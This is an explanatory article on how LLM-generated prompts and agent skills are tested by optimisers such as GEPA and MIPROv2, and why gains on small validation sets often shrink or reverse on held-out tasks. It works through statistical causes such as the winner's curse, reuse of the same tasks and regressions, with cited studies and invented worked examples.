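# Testing LLM-written prompts and skills on unseen tasks: why validation gains often fail to transfer

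## How generated prompts and skills are tested before use

A prompt is the text that tells a large language model what to do, including the request, any instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. A skill is a reusable written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that goes into the model's context (the text it works from) to guide a family of tasks, such as filling in PDF forms. People used to write both by hand, but language models now write many of them. Automated systems test the results on a small set of tasks and keep the versions that score higher. The gain often shrinks on new tasks, and sometimes it disappears or becomes a loss. A new version can also raise the average score while making the model fail tasks it used to get right.

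### What a skill contains

Anthropic launched its Agent Skills format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. *What are skills*, the introduction to the standard, describes a skill as a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md, with a name and a description followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also include scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that an agent (a model that works in steps and can use tools) starts with only the name and description of each installed skill in its context. If a task seems to match a description, the agent opens the body of SKILL.md, and it opens other files only when it needs them. Anthropic's PDF skill, for example, keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file so that the agent loads them only when it has a form to fill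 in.

An invented skill for spreadsheet work could be as short as this:

- Trigger (the description): use when a task asks for totals or averages in a spreadsheet.
- Rule: write a formula into the cell, never a finished number.
- Check: recalculate the file and confirm that no cell shows an error.

Only the trigger stays in context all the time. The rule is good advice for a budget that somebody will update next month, but bad advice for a file that another program will import as plain numbers. If the model used to write plain numbers there, the skill breaks a task that worked. This is overgeneralisation, in which the model applies a rule that helps on some tasks to others where its earlier behaviour was right. The description can also cause failures. In *Improving skill-creator*, a 2026 update to a tool for writing skills, Anthropic warns that a description that is too broad triggers the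 skill on the wrong tasks, and one that is too narrow never triggers it.

Prompts and skills differ mainly in when they load. In *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) count a standing instruction to format every reply as JSON as a plain prompt, because it is in context for every task. They count a procedure for reworking React web components as a skill, because it loads only when the model meets such code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, also require a skill to have a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a rule for when to stop, and an interface through which an agent can call it. The difference in loading matters for testing because an edit to an always-present prompt can change the outcome of any task, while an edit to a skill's body can only affect tasks on which the skill loads. Otherwise, much the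 same tools work on both, since both are text that a program can edit, run and score.

### The propose, score and accept loop

An optimiser is a system that uses a language model to propose changes to a prompt or skill and keeps some of them. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, wrote down a general propose-score-update procedure that covers several earlier systems. With an explicit acceptance step, it goes roughly like this:

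1. The optimiser starts from a seed, the prompt or skill that somebody already has, and runs the model with it on a batch of training tasks. It saves a full record of each attempt: reasoning, tool calls, answers, error messages.
2. A language model, which may or may not be the one doing the tasks, reads the failures (often the successes as well) and diagnoses what went wrong.
3. That model writes a candidate, a proposed new version. The current version, which the candidate would replace, is the incumbent.
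4. The optimiser runs the candidate on the validation set, the tasks on which it compares candidates and chooses among them. Papers also call this the dev, selection or verification set.
5. A gate, the rule for acceptance, decides. The simplest gate is greedy acceptance: any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on the validation set gets in. It becomes the new incumbent, and the loop goes back to step 1 until the budget runs out.
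6. At the end, the developers run the final version once on a held-out test set, tasks that played no part in writing or choosing any candidate.

What a user cares about is the average score over all tasks of the kind, most of which nobody has collected. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, accordingly write the goal as an expectation over a distribution of tasks. In simplified notation, let μ(p, x) stand for the score between 0 and 1 that version p earns on task x. Then:

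S(p) = E[μ(p, x)], over tasks x drawn from the distribution

V(p) = (1/n) · Σ μ(p, xᵢ), over the n validation tasks

Greedy acceptance checks whether V(candidate) > V(incumbent). The hope is that S(candidate) > S(incumbent) comes along with it, which it need not do, especially when n is small. The average on the held-out test set, T(p), gives a fairer estimate of S(p). The overstatement is the gain measured on the validation set minus the gain on held-out tasks:

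overstatement = [V(final) − V(seed)] − [T(final) − T(seed)]

Agrawal and colleagues use a related figure, the "generalization gap", which is V(final) − T(final). The two figures agree only if the seed scores the same on both sets. If the validation tasks are easier, there is a gap even when the whole gain carries over.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) follows this loop closely but adds a filter before the validation set. It runs a prompt on a small random batch of training tasks. A model then reads the traces and any text from the grader, such as a compiler error, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than its parent on that same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on every validation task. To pick the next prompt to revise, GEPA takes the prompts that have the best score so far on at least one validation task and drops any that another prompt dominates.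 It then draws one of the rest at random, with better odds for prompts that have the best score on more tasks.

GEPA uses per-task scores to choose which prompts to revise, which keeps specialised prompts in the search for longer. Always revising the top scorer tends to get the search stuck. Across four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with GEPA's rule and 6.1 points with the top-scorer rule. When the budget runs out, though, GEPA selects the final prompt by its validation average alone.

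Generated prompts can be long. For one step of a question-answering system, the seed prompt was a single line asking for a search query based on a question and a summary. GEPA's version is a detailed brief that includes a warning against paraphrasing the original question and a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. It mixes general advice with what looks like material left over from a particular task, without labeling either.

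MIPRO, an optimiser published by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues in 2024, works in three stages. First, it runs the system on training inputs and keeps the successful traces as worked examples. A model then writes a batch of instructions, using summaries of the data and the program. Finally, a Bayesian search tries combinations of instructions and examples on small random batches, using past scores to predict which combinations will do well. MIPRO periodically runs a full evaluation of the combinations with the highest mean scores, and it returns the one that scores best in these full evaluations. Its successor, MIPROv2, has the same three stages, according to DSPy, the programming framework that distributes the tool. Unlike GEPA's search, MIPRO's chooses only among existing texts, so a failure late in the search cannot lead to a new instruction. In the 2024 description, the full evaluation runs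 on the training set, so the tasks that supply the worked examples are also used to rank the results.

### How a validation set stops being unseen

Agrawal and colleagues give the optimiser only scores from the validation tasks, not their content. This prevents a prompt from copying answers, but the prompt can still fit those particular tasks because the scores decide which versions survive. After a few dozen such decisions, the final prompt has in effect adapted to tasks that its writer never read. Each score also depends partly on luck, and picking the highest one favours prompts that were lucky, so the winning score tends to be too high. This bias is known as the winner's curse. Scoring a single prompt fixed in advance on the same tasks would avoid it.

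A test set becomes another validation set when a developer uses it to choose between results, for example by trying five optimisers and publishing only the best test score.

A bigger validation set would make scores more reliable, but it costs money, and most of GEPA's runs already go to validation. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed only 79 to 737 runs on training tasks to reach its best performance, while the total budgets with Qwen3 8B were between 1,839 and 7,051 runs. They suggest saving runs by validating on smaller sets or on changing subsets. That would make the search cheaper, but each score would depend more on luck because it would be based on fewer tasks.

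### Repairs and regressions

Even a perfectly accurate average leaves something out. Take an invented case of 100 tasks, each run once with the old version of a skill and once with the new one:

| | Solved after the change | Failed after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 51 | 9 (regressions) | 60 |
| Failed before | 15 (repairs) | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The score rises from 60 to 66, which would probably be reported as "+6 points". The change repaired 15 tasks that had failed before and caused regressions on 9 that had succeeded. The net gain is repairs minus regressions, here 6. Only the 24 tasks with different outcomes, called discordant tasks, provide evidence about which version is better; the other 76 do not. A different edit with 6 repairs and no regressions would also score 66, and greedy acceptance would not distinguish between the two.

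How much the nine broken tasks matter depends on what the tasks are. If they are exam questions, the breakages may not matter much. If they are payroll runs that worked last month, the change has broken 9 of 60, or about one in seven, and the 15 repairs do not help the people affected. A gate can take this into account with a regression budget, which limits how many previously solved tasks a candidate may break and still be accepted. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reports that SkillGen, a skill optimiser from 2026, counts regressions against repairs when it selects a skill. Models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so a few of the 24 tasks might have flipped without any edit.

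### From prompt search to skill optimisers

Early systems searched for a better wording of a single instruction. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues list APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt, from 2023 and 2024, as examples. OPRO gave a model a list of earlier instructions with their scores and asked it for a better one. APO kept several top candidates in each round. DSPy includes a simpler method, COPRO, which improves instructions by hill-climbing on the training set. In 2024, MIPRO extended the search to pipelines of several model calls, where the final answer's score does not show which call went wrong. It beat the baseline optimisers on five of seven tasks, by as much as 13% in accuracy.

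GEPA (2025) relied more on detailed reading of failures than on scores. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it gained an average of 12.2 points over six benchmarks, compared with 5.6 for MIPROv2. Work on reusable skills developed separately from prompt optimization. Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, saved programs that had worked in the game and reused them. In 2026, new methods combined the two approaches. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* trains a skill file by having a separate model read the attempts and propose small additions, deletions and replacements. It keeps an edit only if the edit raises the validation score, and the final file typically contains one to four edits. SkillGrad and SkillGen appeared in the same months. Of the 124 papers on changing skill libraries that Li collected, two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

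Now that many systems can write skills, surveys have shifted their attention to what happens afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) separates acquiring a skill from later revising and validating it. Jiang and colleagues consider verifying skills before admission, rather than generating them, the key obstacle. They propose testing each new skill on held-out tasks, much as software teams test code before merging it. Li similarly argues that plausible candidates are easy to produce, and that a library improves only if this check filters them well.

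The evidence that checking skills before use helps is decent but uneven. Jiang and colleagues rely on SkillsBench, a set of 86 tasks on which human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, while skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because the skills also differed in who wrote them. Li cites a cleaner test, in which the SkillsBench pass rate of a system called CoEvoSkills fell from 71.1% to 41.1% when its developers removed the component that verifies skills. Li concludes only that some verification usually beats none, not that more is always better.

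Of the 19 systems that Badhe and colleagues compare, 17 check a skill in some way before storing it, so the problem is not only missing gates. Several have a language model read the skill and judge its clarity or redundancy. Badhe and colleagues warn that such judges are prone to flattery and miss subtle errors. These judges also do not count repairs or regressions. Optimisers that do run the tasks can instead overfit the validation set used to decide what they keep, a weakness Li identifies in SkillOpt, SkillGrad and SkillGen.

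## Why the best score on a small validation set is too high

A gain on the validation set can disappear on new tasks for four reasons. First, scores on a small set of tasks are partly luck. Second, an optimiser compares several of these scores and keeps the best, which favours lucky candidates. Third, it reuses the same tasks for the next comparison, so luck from earlier rounds stays in the scores. Fourth, later tasks may differ from the validation tasks, so even a real gain may not carry over. A larger validation set reduces the first three problems, but it can't fix a wrong mix of tasks.

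### Sampling noise

In the simplest case, one candidate is chosen in advance, and both it and the incumbent run once on each of n validation tasks. The measured gain is the net gain divided by n. *SkillGen* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way and states that it is unbiased if the tasks are independent draws from the distribution of interest and the choice of skill does not depend on them. "Unbiased" means that the errors average out over many possible validation sets, but on any one set the measured gain can be far off.

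How far depends on the discordant tasks, because all the others contribute zero. Let q be the probability that a task is discordant and Δ the true gain. Then:

v = q − Δ²

standard error of the measured gain = √(v/n)

Here v is the variance of a single task's contribution (+1, −1 or 0). *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports values of roughly 0.03 to 0.2 for models that rewrote their own instructions. With v = 0.15, the standard error is about 9.7 points on 16 tasks and 2.4 points on 256. The set would need about 670 tasks for a true gain of 3 points to equal two standard errors.

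In the invented example of 100 tasks with 15 repairs and 9 regressions, the standard error is 4.9 points, so the gain of 6 points is only 1.2 standard errors above zero. The alternative edit, with 6 repairs and no regressions, has the same gain but a standard error of 2.4 points, so its gain is 2.5 standard errors above zero. When two edits have the same gain, the one that changes the outcome of fewer tasks is easier to judge and safer for users.

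Skills can change the outcome of many tasks while producing only a modest net change. *The Regression Tax* (2026), a study of why skills help and hurt agents, counted 553 repairs (failures that became passes) and 324 regressions (passes that became failures). The net gain of 229 therefore came from 877 changed outcomes.

Some tasks flip between pass and fail even when the prompt is not edited. If a model solves a task with probability p on each run, two runs of the same prompt differ in outcome with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is 0.5. Even with settings meant to make the output repeatable, Hu and Tang saw up to 9.8% of outcomes on grade-school maths problems change between runs of one instruction. Running each task several times and averaging reduces this noise, but not the noise that comes from having few tasks.

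### Picking the best of several candidates

When an optimiser writes several candidates, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, even if every individual score is unbiased. This is called the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) cites Harrison and March (1984) and Smith and Winkler (2006) for the classic account.

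Hu and Tang adapt it to loops that improve prompts. In each round, K candidates face the same incumbent on the same n tasks, and the measured gain of candidate k has three parts:

measured gain of k = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

- Δₖ is the candidate's true gain. Across candidates, it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. A negative μ means that the typical proposal does harm.
- c is an error that all candidates in the round share. If the incumbent happened to do badly on these tasks, every candidate looks better than it is.
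- ηₖ is the error that belongs to candidate k alone, with standard deviation e_η.

The variances of c and ηₖ add up to v/n, the squared standard error from before. Since all candidates get the same c, it cannot affect which one comes first. It does affect whether the winner appears to beat the incumbent. The average overstatement of the best-measured candidate, before any gate, is then (with Hu and Tang's subscripts simplified):

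overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ + E[c]

In this formula, σ² = s² + e_η² is the variance of the measured gains within a round, leaving out the shared error. h² = s²/σ² is the share of that variance that comes from real differences between candidates. κ is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. E[c] is the average shared error, which is zero if the tasks are new. On average, the winner's measured gain is σκ above the mean of its round, and only a fraction h² of that lead is real.

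The table applies the formula to an invented case with v = 0.15 and a true spread s of 5 points. It assumes that half of the error variance is shared, which is close to what Hu and Tang found for rewrites of a single instruction.

| Validation tasks | Standard error of one measured gain | Overstatement, best of 4 | Overstatement, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.7 points | 5.7 points | 9.8 points |
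| 64 | 4.8 points | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 256 | 2.4 points | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |

With 16 times as many tasks, the standard error here drops to a quarter and the overstatement to about a tenth, because the winner depends more on real differences between candidates and less on luck. If the candidates were all equally good (s = 0), the winner's whole lead would be luck, and the overstatement would shrink only as fast as the standard error.

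Selection can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. If the average proposal lowers the true score by 5 points, then with the same 16 tasks and four candidates, the winner will on average show a gain of 3.7 points but have a true effect of −2.0. With sixteen candidates, the average true effect improves to about +0.2, but the measured gain rises to 10.0. Trying more candidates therefore improves the pick but makes the reported gain less trustworthy.

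### Why accepted candidates are luckier still

The formula describes the best candidate in a round, whether or not it is accepted. Greedy acceptance rejects that candidate if its measured gain is zero or negative. The rejected candidates were disproportionately unlucky, so the accepted ones were luckier on average than the formula implies.

Hu and Tang illustrate this with a single candidate whose true effect is minus one standard error. Because it isn't chosen from several candidates, its measured effect is right on average. But it is accepted only if noise raises the measured effect by more than one standard error. This happens about 16% of the time, and in those cases noise adds about 1.53 standard errors on average. On 16 tasks with v = 0.15, the change lowers the true score by 9.7 points but shows an average gain of about 5 points when accepted.

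The same calculation gives a smaller bias for better proposals. If an accepted candidate has no true effect, its score is too high by 0.8 standard errors on average. If its true effect is plus one standard error, the average error is 0.3. Accepted candidates are therefore least reliable when most proposals are bad. Hu and Tang found that most proposals after the first rewrite were harmful.

### Nine tasks and a useless candidate

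People often set a stricter gate for small validation sets, expecting a clear margin to rule out luck. Suppose the gate requires a net gain of at least two tasks out of nine, or 22 percentage points. Suppose also that a candidate has no effect on average, with a 15% chance of fixing each task, a 15% chance of breaking it, and a 70% chance of leaving its result unchanged.

The candidate passes if its repairs outnumber its regressions by two or more, which has a probability of about 18%. When it passes, the average net gain is about 2.5 tasks, so the log would show an improvement of 27 points from a change that does not improve the average score.

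If an optimiser tries eight candidates like this, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.82⁸, or about 79%, if their results were independent. In practice the results are correlated, because the candidates are rewrites of one text and are compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks. Hu and Tang's figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.56 between the measurement errors of two candidates in the same round. With a correlation of one half, a rough normal approximation puts the chance that at least one of the eight useless candidates passes at a little over 50%.

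A fixed net gain gets easier to reach by luck as the validation set grows, so the required gain has to be judged relative to the set's size. If the set grew from nine tasks to 90 and the required net gain stayed at 2, the same useless candidate would pass more often, about 39% of the time. If the required gain were raised to 20, it would pass about once in 10,000 tries.

### Reusing the same tasks round after round

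Each comparison so far has used new tasks, but most optimisers keep one validation set for the whole run, so the candidates in round ten descend from versions that beat others on those same tasks. Statisticians call it adaptive data analysis when earlier results on a dataset influence what someone tests on it next. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2014) describes this as an implicit multiple-comparisons problem that standard significance levels do not account for.

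In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use a simulation to show how large the effect can get. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 attributes each, all random noise, and labeled every record by coin flip. They used half the records for training and half as the holdout. The simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was large enough in both. The analyst then built a classifier that predicted the label by a vote of the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could truly do better than 50% on random labels.

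Each attribute was selected partly because its correlation with the label on the holdout happened to point in the right direction. One such chance correlation barely raises the holdout score, but the effect adds up when 500 attributes vote. The holdout had 10,000 records, so size alone did not prevent this. A skill built rule by rule can go wrong in a similar way if each rule is kept because the validation score rose slightly.

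Dwork and colleagues also give a way to count the hidden comparisons. If the feedback from a dataset so far could have taken 2ᵏ different forms, up to 2ᵏ candidates might come next. A guarantee that fails with probability β for a candidate fixed in advance may then fail with probability up to 2ᵏβ. Twenty accept-or-reject decisions allow about a million histories, and all of them count even though the loop ran only one, because the validation results determined which one it ran.

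These are worst cases, and the effect is often smaller in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares two bounds on the error when k models share a test set of size n. For models chosen independently of the test data, the error is on the order of √(log k / n). For models chosen adaptively, it can reach the order of √(k/n), which at k = 100 is nearly five times as large if constants are ignored. The paper examines why ImageNet, a heavily reused image benchmark, had not shown errors that large. Part of the reason is that the models resemble each other, so testing many of them gives fewer distinct chances of a high score by luck. Pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

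That should help with prompt rewrites too, since they are also similar to one another. But it is only weak reassurance, because ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that, under the standard bound, a set of that size can be used to test more than 250,000 models fixed in advance, with a 95% probability that every score is within one point of its true value. A set of 16 or 64 tasks can test far fewer candidates with that accuracy.

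### Lock-in

Reusing the validation tasks also affects which candidates get accepted later. The error in a measured gain is the error in the candidate's score minus the error in the incumbent's score. After a few rounds, the incumbent has won partly by luck on these same tasks, so its score is too high, which lowers every later measured gain. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

Suppose the incumbent truly solves 60% of tasks but got 12 of the 16 validation tasks right, or 75%. A new candidate that truly solves 68% is clearly better. But if the luck that raised the incumbent's score doesn't also raise the candidate's, the candidate will score about 68% on average, 7 points below the incumbent. To replace the incumbent, it must get at least 13 tasks right, and the chance of that is about one in five.

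Lock-in has the same effect as a stricter acceptance gate. It keeps out harmful candidates as well as good ones, which gives some protection when most proposals are harmful. Drawing new tasks every round would remove that protection. In Hu and Tang's theoretical case, all proposals are equally harmful and every round draws a new set, so under greedy acceptance true performance keeps falling while each accepted change shows a gain on validation. For example, if each round tests four candidates on 16 new tasks, and each candidate is 2 points worse than the incumbent, the loop would accept a candidate in about 73% of rounds at the noise levels used in the table. It would lose about 15 points over ten rounds.

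The strength of lock-in depends on how much of the incumbent's luck carries over to a rewrite. A candidate that keeps most of the incumbent's text will probably solve many of the same tasks, including those the incumbent got right by chance, which lowers the hidden threshold. Hu and Tang found that the gains from later accepted changes were less overstated than the new-task model would predict. This is consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate the cause.

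Lock-in limits further gains, but the score already recorded stays inflated. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops, the final version's validation score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that people easily mix up. The first is which candidate scored best on the tasks used in the search, and the second is how well, on average, the result would do on new tasks if someone ran the whole search again. The two have the same answer when there is no search, but after a search the winner's validation score can be used to answer only the first.

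Held-out tasks remove the bias from selection and reuse, but they don't correct a flawed score. Bastani and colleagues built a simulated refugee-matching problem in which no way of assigning refugees to cities could beat random assignment. The usual evaluation method, which fills in unobserved outcomes with a predictive model, still showed employment gains of around 60%. Their theoretical examples show that splitting the data does not solve this if the model's errors are systematic. Similarly, if a language model grades the answers and gives long ones higher scores, a skill that makes answers longer will also score well on held-out tasks. Grading with unit tests or exact answers leaves less room for this kind of bias.

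### When later tasks differ from the validation tasks

A score can fall on new data even if the old test set was never reused. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. They split the drop into an adaptivity gap (from reuse of the old test set), a distribution gap (from a difference between old and new images) and sampling error.

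Sampling error was only about one point either way for 10,000 images, too small to explain the drop in accuracy. Each point of progress on the old ImageNet test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. If reuse of the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their developers had the longest time to adapt to those sets. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of the new images, accuracies almost exactly matched those on the old ImageNet set, so they concluded that the drop came mainly from slightly harder images. The old scores were too high but the gains were not, so the overstatement as defined earlier was if anything negative.

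With skills, a change in difficulty can do more damage, because it can turn a real gain into a loss. Let b be the share of tasks that the model solves without the change. Let r be the repair rate, the share of its failures that the change fixes, and d the break rate, the share of its successes that the change ruins. Then:

net effect = (1 − b) · r − b · d

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses the same identity for models that revise their own answers. Suppose a skill repairs 30% of failures and breaks 10% of successes. If the model solves half of the validation tasks without the skill, the net effect is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1, a gain of 10 points. If it solves 80% of users' tasks without the skill, the net effect is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1, a loss of 2 points, because there are fewer failures to repair and more successes to break. The skill breaks even when the model's success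 rate without it, b, equals r/(r + d), where r is the share of failures repaired and d is the share of successes broken. Here that is 75%.

The baseline can go up because users' tasks are easier or because someone moves the skill to a stronger model. It can also be too low from the start, because developers tend to collect tasks that went wrong. On a validation set made only of failures, the baseline b is zero, so this skill would gain 30 points and could not cause any regressions. Some tasks in such a set would also appear repaired even if nothing had changed. If the model solves a task half the time and the developer saved it after one failed run, rerunning the old version has a 50% chance of "repairing" it.

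The calculation assumes that r and d stay the same across tasks, but they may change. Chen and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks under two sets of prompts, one of which often cut answers off. Self-revision appeared harmful under one set and helpful under the other, mostly because the grading program could read the final answer in some runs and not in others. The part of the effect that came from cases where both answers were readable stayed small and stable. If the repairs are largely answers that became readable, they may disappear when somebody raises the length limit.

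### Telling overgeneralisation from noise

More precisely, a skill overgeneralises if a rule that repairs some tasks also applies to a recognisable kind of task that the model used to handle correctly, and makes the model fail on that kind more often than it would if rerun with the old version. The earlier spreadsheet rule, "always write a formula", overgeneralises on files that another program will import as plain numbers.

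This is a real effect of the skill, and adding more validation tasks in the same mix would not remove it. In the example with a break rate of 10%, the 10-point gain was correct for the validation mix. Noise, by contrast, is the difference between the measured gain and the true gain for a given mix. It can make the measured gain too high or too low, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

*SkillEvoReg* (2026) describes how such rules arise. An optimiser infers each update from a few recent attempts, but the update stays in the skill and affects later tasks. A detail that helped in those attempts can become a broad instruction, which the paper calls semantic specialization. When this harms behaviour that the previous skill supported, the result is an update-induced regression. Both can happen without bad luck on the validation set.

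The two problems overlap in small sets. If the import files make up 5% of all spreadsheet tasks, a random set of nine tasks has a 0.95⁹, or about 63%, chance of containing none. The gate could not detect the damage in that case, even though the tasks came from exactly the right distribution. With 64 tasks, the chance falls to about 4%, but two or three such files would still have little effect on the average.

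Running the old version again helps to separate regressions caused by the change from noise. In the example of 100 tasks, the change broke 9 of the 60 that the model had solved. If a second run of the old version also fails 5 of those 60, only about 4 of the 9 regressions are likely to come from the change. A developer can look for those by rerunning both versions on the broken tasks to see which ones the new version keeps failing. If these tasks have something in common, such as an export format, new tasks with the same feature will probably fail too. If they have nothing in common and pass on the next run, the failures were probably noise.

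## Experiments that score every proposed change on unseen tasks

To measure how much of a validation gain was luck, researchers have to rescore the same versions on many tasks the optimiser never used. Hu and Tang did this for a loop in which Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. They scored each accepted version on 600 held-out items and, in some runs, every rejected candidate as well. They then ran the same kind of check on GEPA and MIPROv2.

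### How the runs worked

Each run starts from a bare seed instruction such as "Classify the question." In every round, a model reads the current instruction, a description of the task, and four items that the solving model got wrong, with the correct answers. It then writes four candidate instructions, under a prompt to keep them short and general. The loop scores the candidates on the validation set, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. A run lasts 20 rounds and uses the same 16, 64 or 256 validation items throughout. Usually one model both solves the items and writes the candidates.

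The three tasks have short answers that a program can check. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 classes by the kind of answer they require, such as a date or a person. In Banking77, it matches each message from a bank customer to one of 77 intents. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems.

In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, mostly three per condition, the writing model's examples of failures came from the validation set, so a larger set also gave it more varied examples. To fix this in the main study, they took the failures from a separate pool of 256 items. They also drew 600 new held-out items, and before the first run they wrote down five hypotheses and the tests for them. They ran each condition eight times, with a 1.5B-parameter model on all three tasks and a 7B model on TREC. A later check found 12 held-out TREC questions that also appeared word for word outside the held-out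 set, but removing them left the main results unchanged.

### Most rewrites after the first do harm

Hu and Tang scored every candidate in 12 combinations of models, tasks and serving software. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of candidates in each combination beat the version they would replace. In all 12, later candidates lowered held-out accuracy on average, by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Even when a larger 14B model wrote instructions for the 1.5B solver, only 9% of later candidates helped on TREC and 20% on each of the other two tasks.

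First-round rewrites improved on the seed more often on TREC, where 75% to 100% of candidates did, than on Banking77 and GSM8K, where at most half of those by Qwen2.5 models did. Each of these figures comes from at most eight candidates.

In Rong He's *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a small Qwen model revised a three-line instruction for 180 reasoning questions after seeing one of its own failures. With the revised instructions, 28% of the previously wrong answers became right, but 31% of the right answers became wrong, and accuracy fell by 19 points on average. More than half of the newly wrong answers failed because the model ran into the length limit, used the wrong format or left out the final answer line. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points when the model kept the original line about length and format, and by 26 points when it rewrote that line.

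In a second study, Rong He put the formatting rules where the model could not edit them, and scores on 240 held-out questions fell by an average of only 0.2 to 1.0 points. The two studies differed in other ways, so protecting the formatting rules may not explain the whole improvement. Hu and Tang's writing model could also change the output format, so such changes may have caused some of the harm in their loops.

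In rounds 11 to 20 of Hu and Tang's fully scored runs, the loops accepted almost no changes. Only 1.7% of candidates in those rounds scored above the incumbent on the validation set, compared with 61% in the first round. On the held-out items, 16% of these later candidates scored above the incumbent. This is consistent with lock-in, where an incumbent's inflated validation score keeps good candidates from being accepted. But most of the held-out gains were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error on 600 items, so many of them may not be real.

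A small exploratory comparison fits the idea that lock-in protects against bad proposals. On TREC with 64 validation items, three runs that drew new items every round accepted 33 changes and gained 14.4 points, while three runs that reused one set accepted 16 and gained 21.3 points. The runs with new items also had fewer valid candidates per round, which could explain part of the difference.

### What the loops reported and what they gained

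The table shows results, in points, from the pre-registered runs with greedy acceptance. "Gain" is the improvement over the seed on held-out items. "Excess" is the final instruction's validation score minus its held-out accuracy.

| Solver and task | Gain, 16 items | Gain, 64 | Gain, 256 | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 64 | Excess, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
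| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The drop in the excess between 16 and 256 items was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

Hu and Tang also tested whether optimizing on a small validation set makes an instruction worse. In exploratory Banking77 runs with 16 validation items, the 1.5B model lost 5.4 points, but there were only three runs and the loss was not significant. It did not replicate in the eight pre-registered loops, which ended 0.6 points below the seed on average, with four losing accuracy. Validation scores in those loops still rose by 12.5 points, so a developer reading the log would have thought the instruction had clearly improved when it was no better than the seed.

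On TREC, larger validation sets also led to better instructions. With 256 items instead of 16, the 1.5B model gained 10.5 points more and the 7B model 6.4 more. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points, well within the noise, probably because TREC left more room for improvement. With the seed instruction, the 1.5B model classified only 10.5% of TREC questions correctly and the 7B model 37.2%. A 141-word instruction that Hu and Tang wrote by hand, defining all 50 labels, raised the 7B model to 54.5%, nearly as large a gain as its loops achieved. On GSM8K, no acceptance rule at any validation set size improved the 1.5B model by more than 3.1 points.

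Rong He found a similar contrast by planting an error in the instruction, a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Two kinds of rewriting loop and GEPA all gained 13 to 15 points on held-out questions by removing the rule. Without the planted rule, none of them gained more than 0.6 points on average. Careful measurement helps a loop choose between candidates, but it can't help much if none of them is better than the current instruction.

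Larger sets did not reduce the share of accepted changes that lowered held-out accuracy. Across the four settings in the table, loops with 16 items accepted 69 changes, of which 19 (28%) lowered accuracy, while loops with 256 items accepted 150, of which 49 (33%) did. Large drops were less common with the larger sets. With 16 items, 19% of accepted changes lowered accuracy by at least 1.8 points, compared with 11% with 256. A loop with a larger set can detect smaller gains, so it also accepts more changes whose true effect is close to zero. The stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

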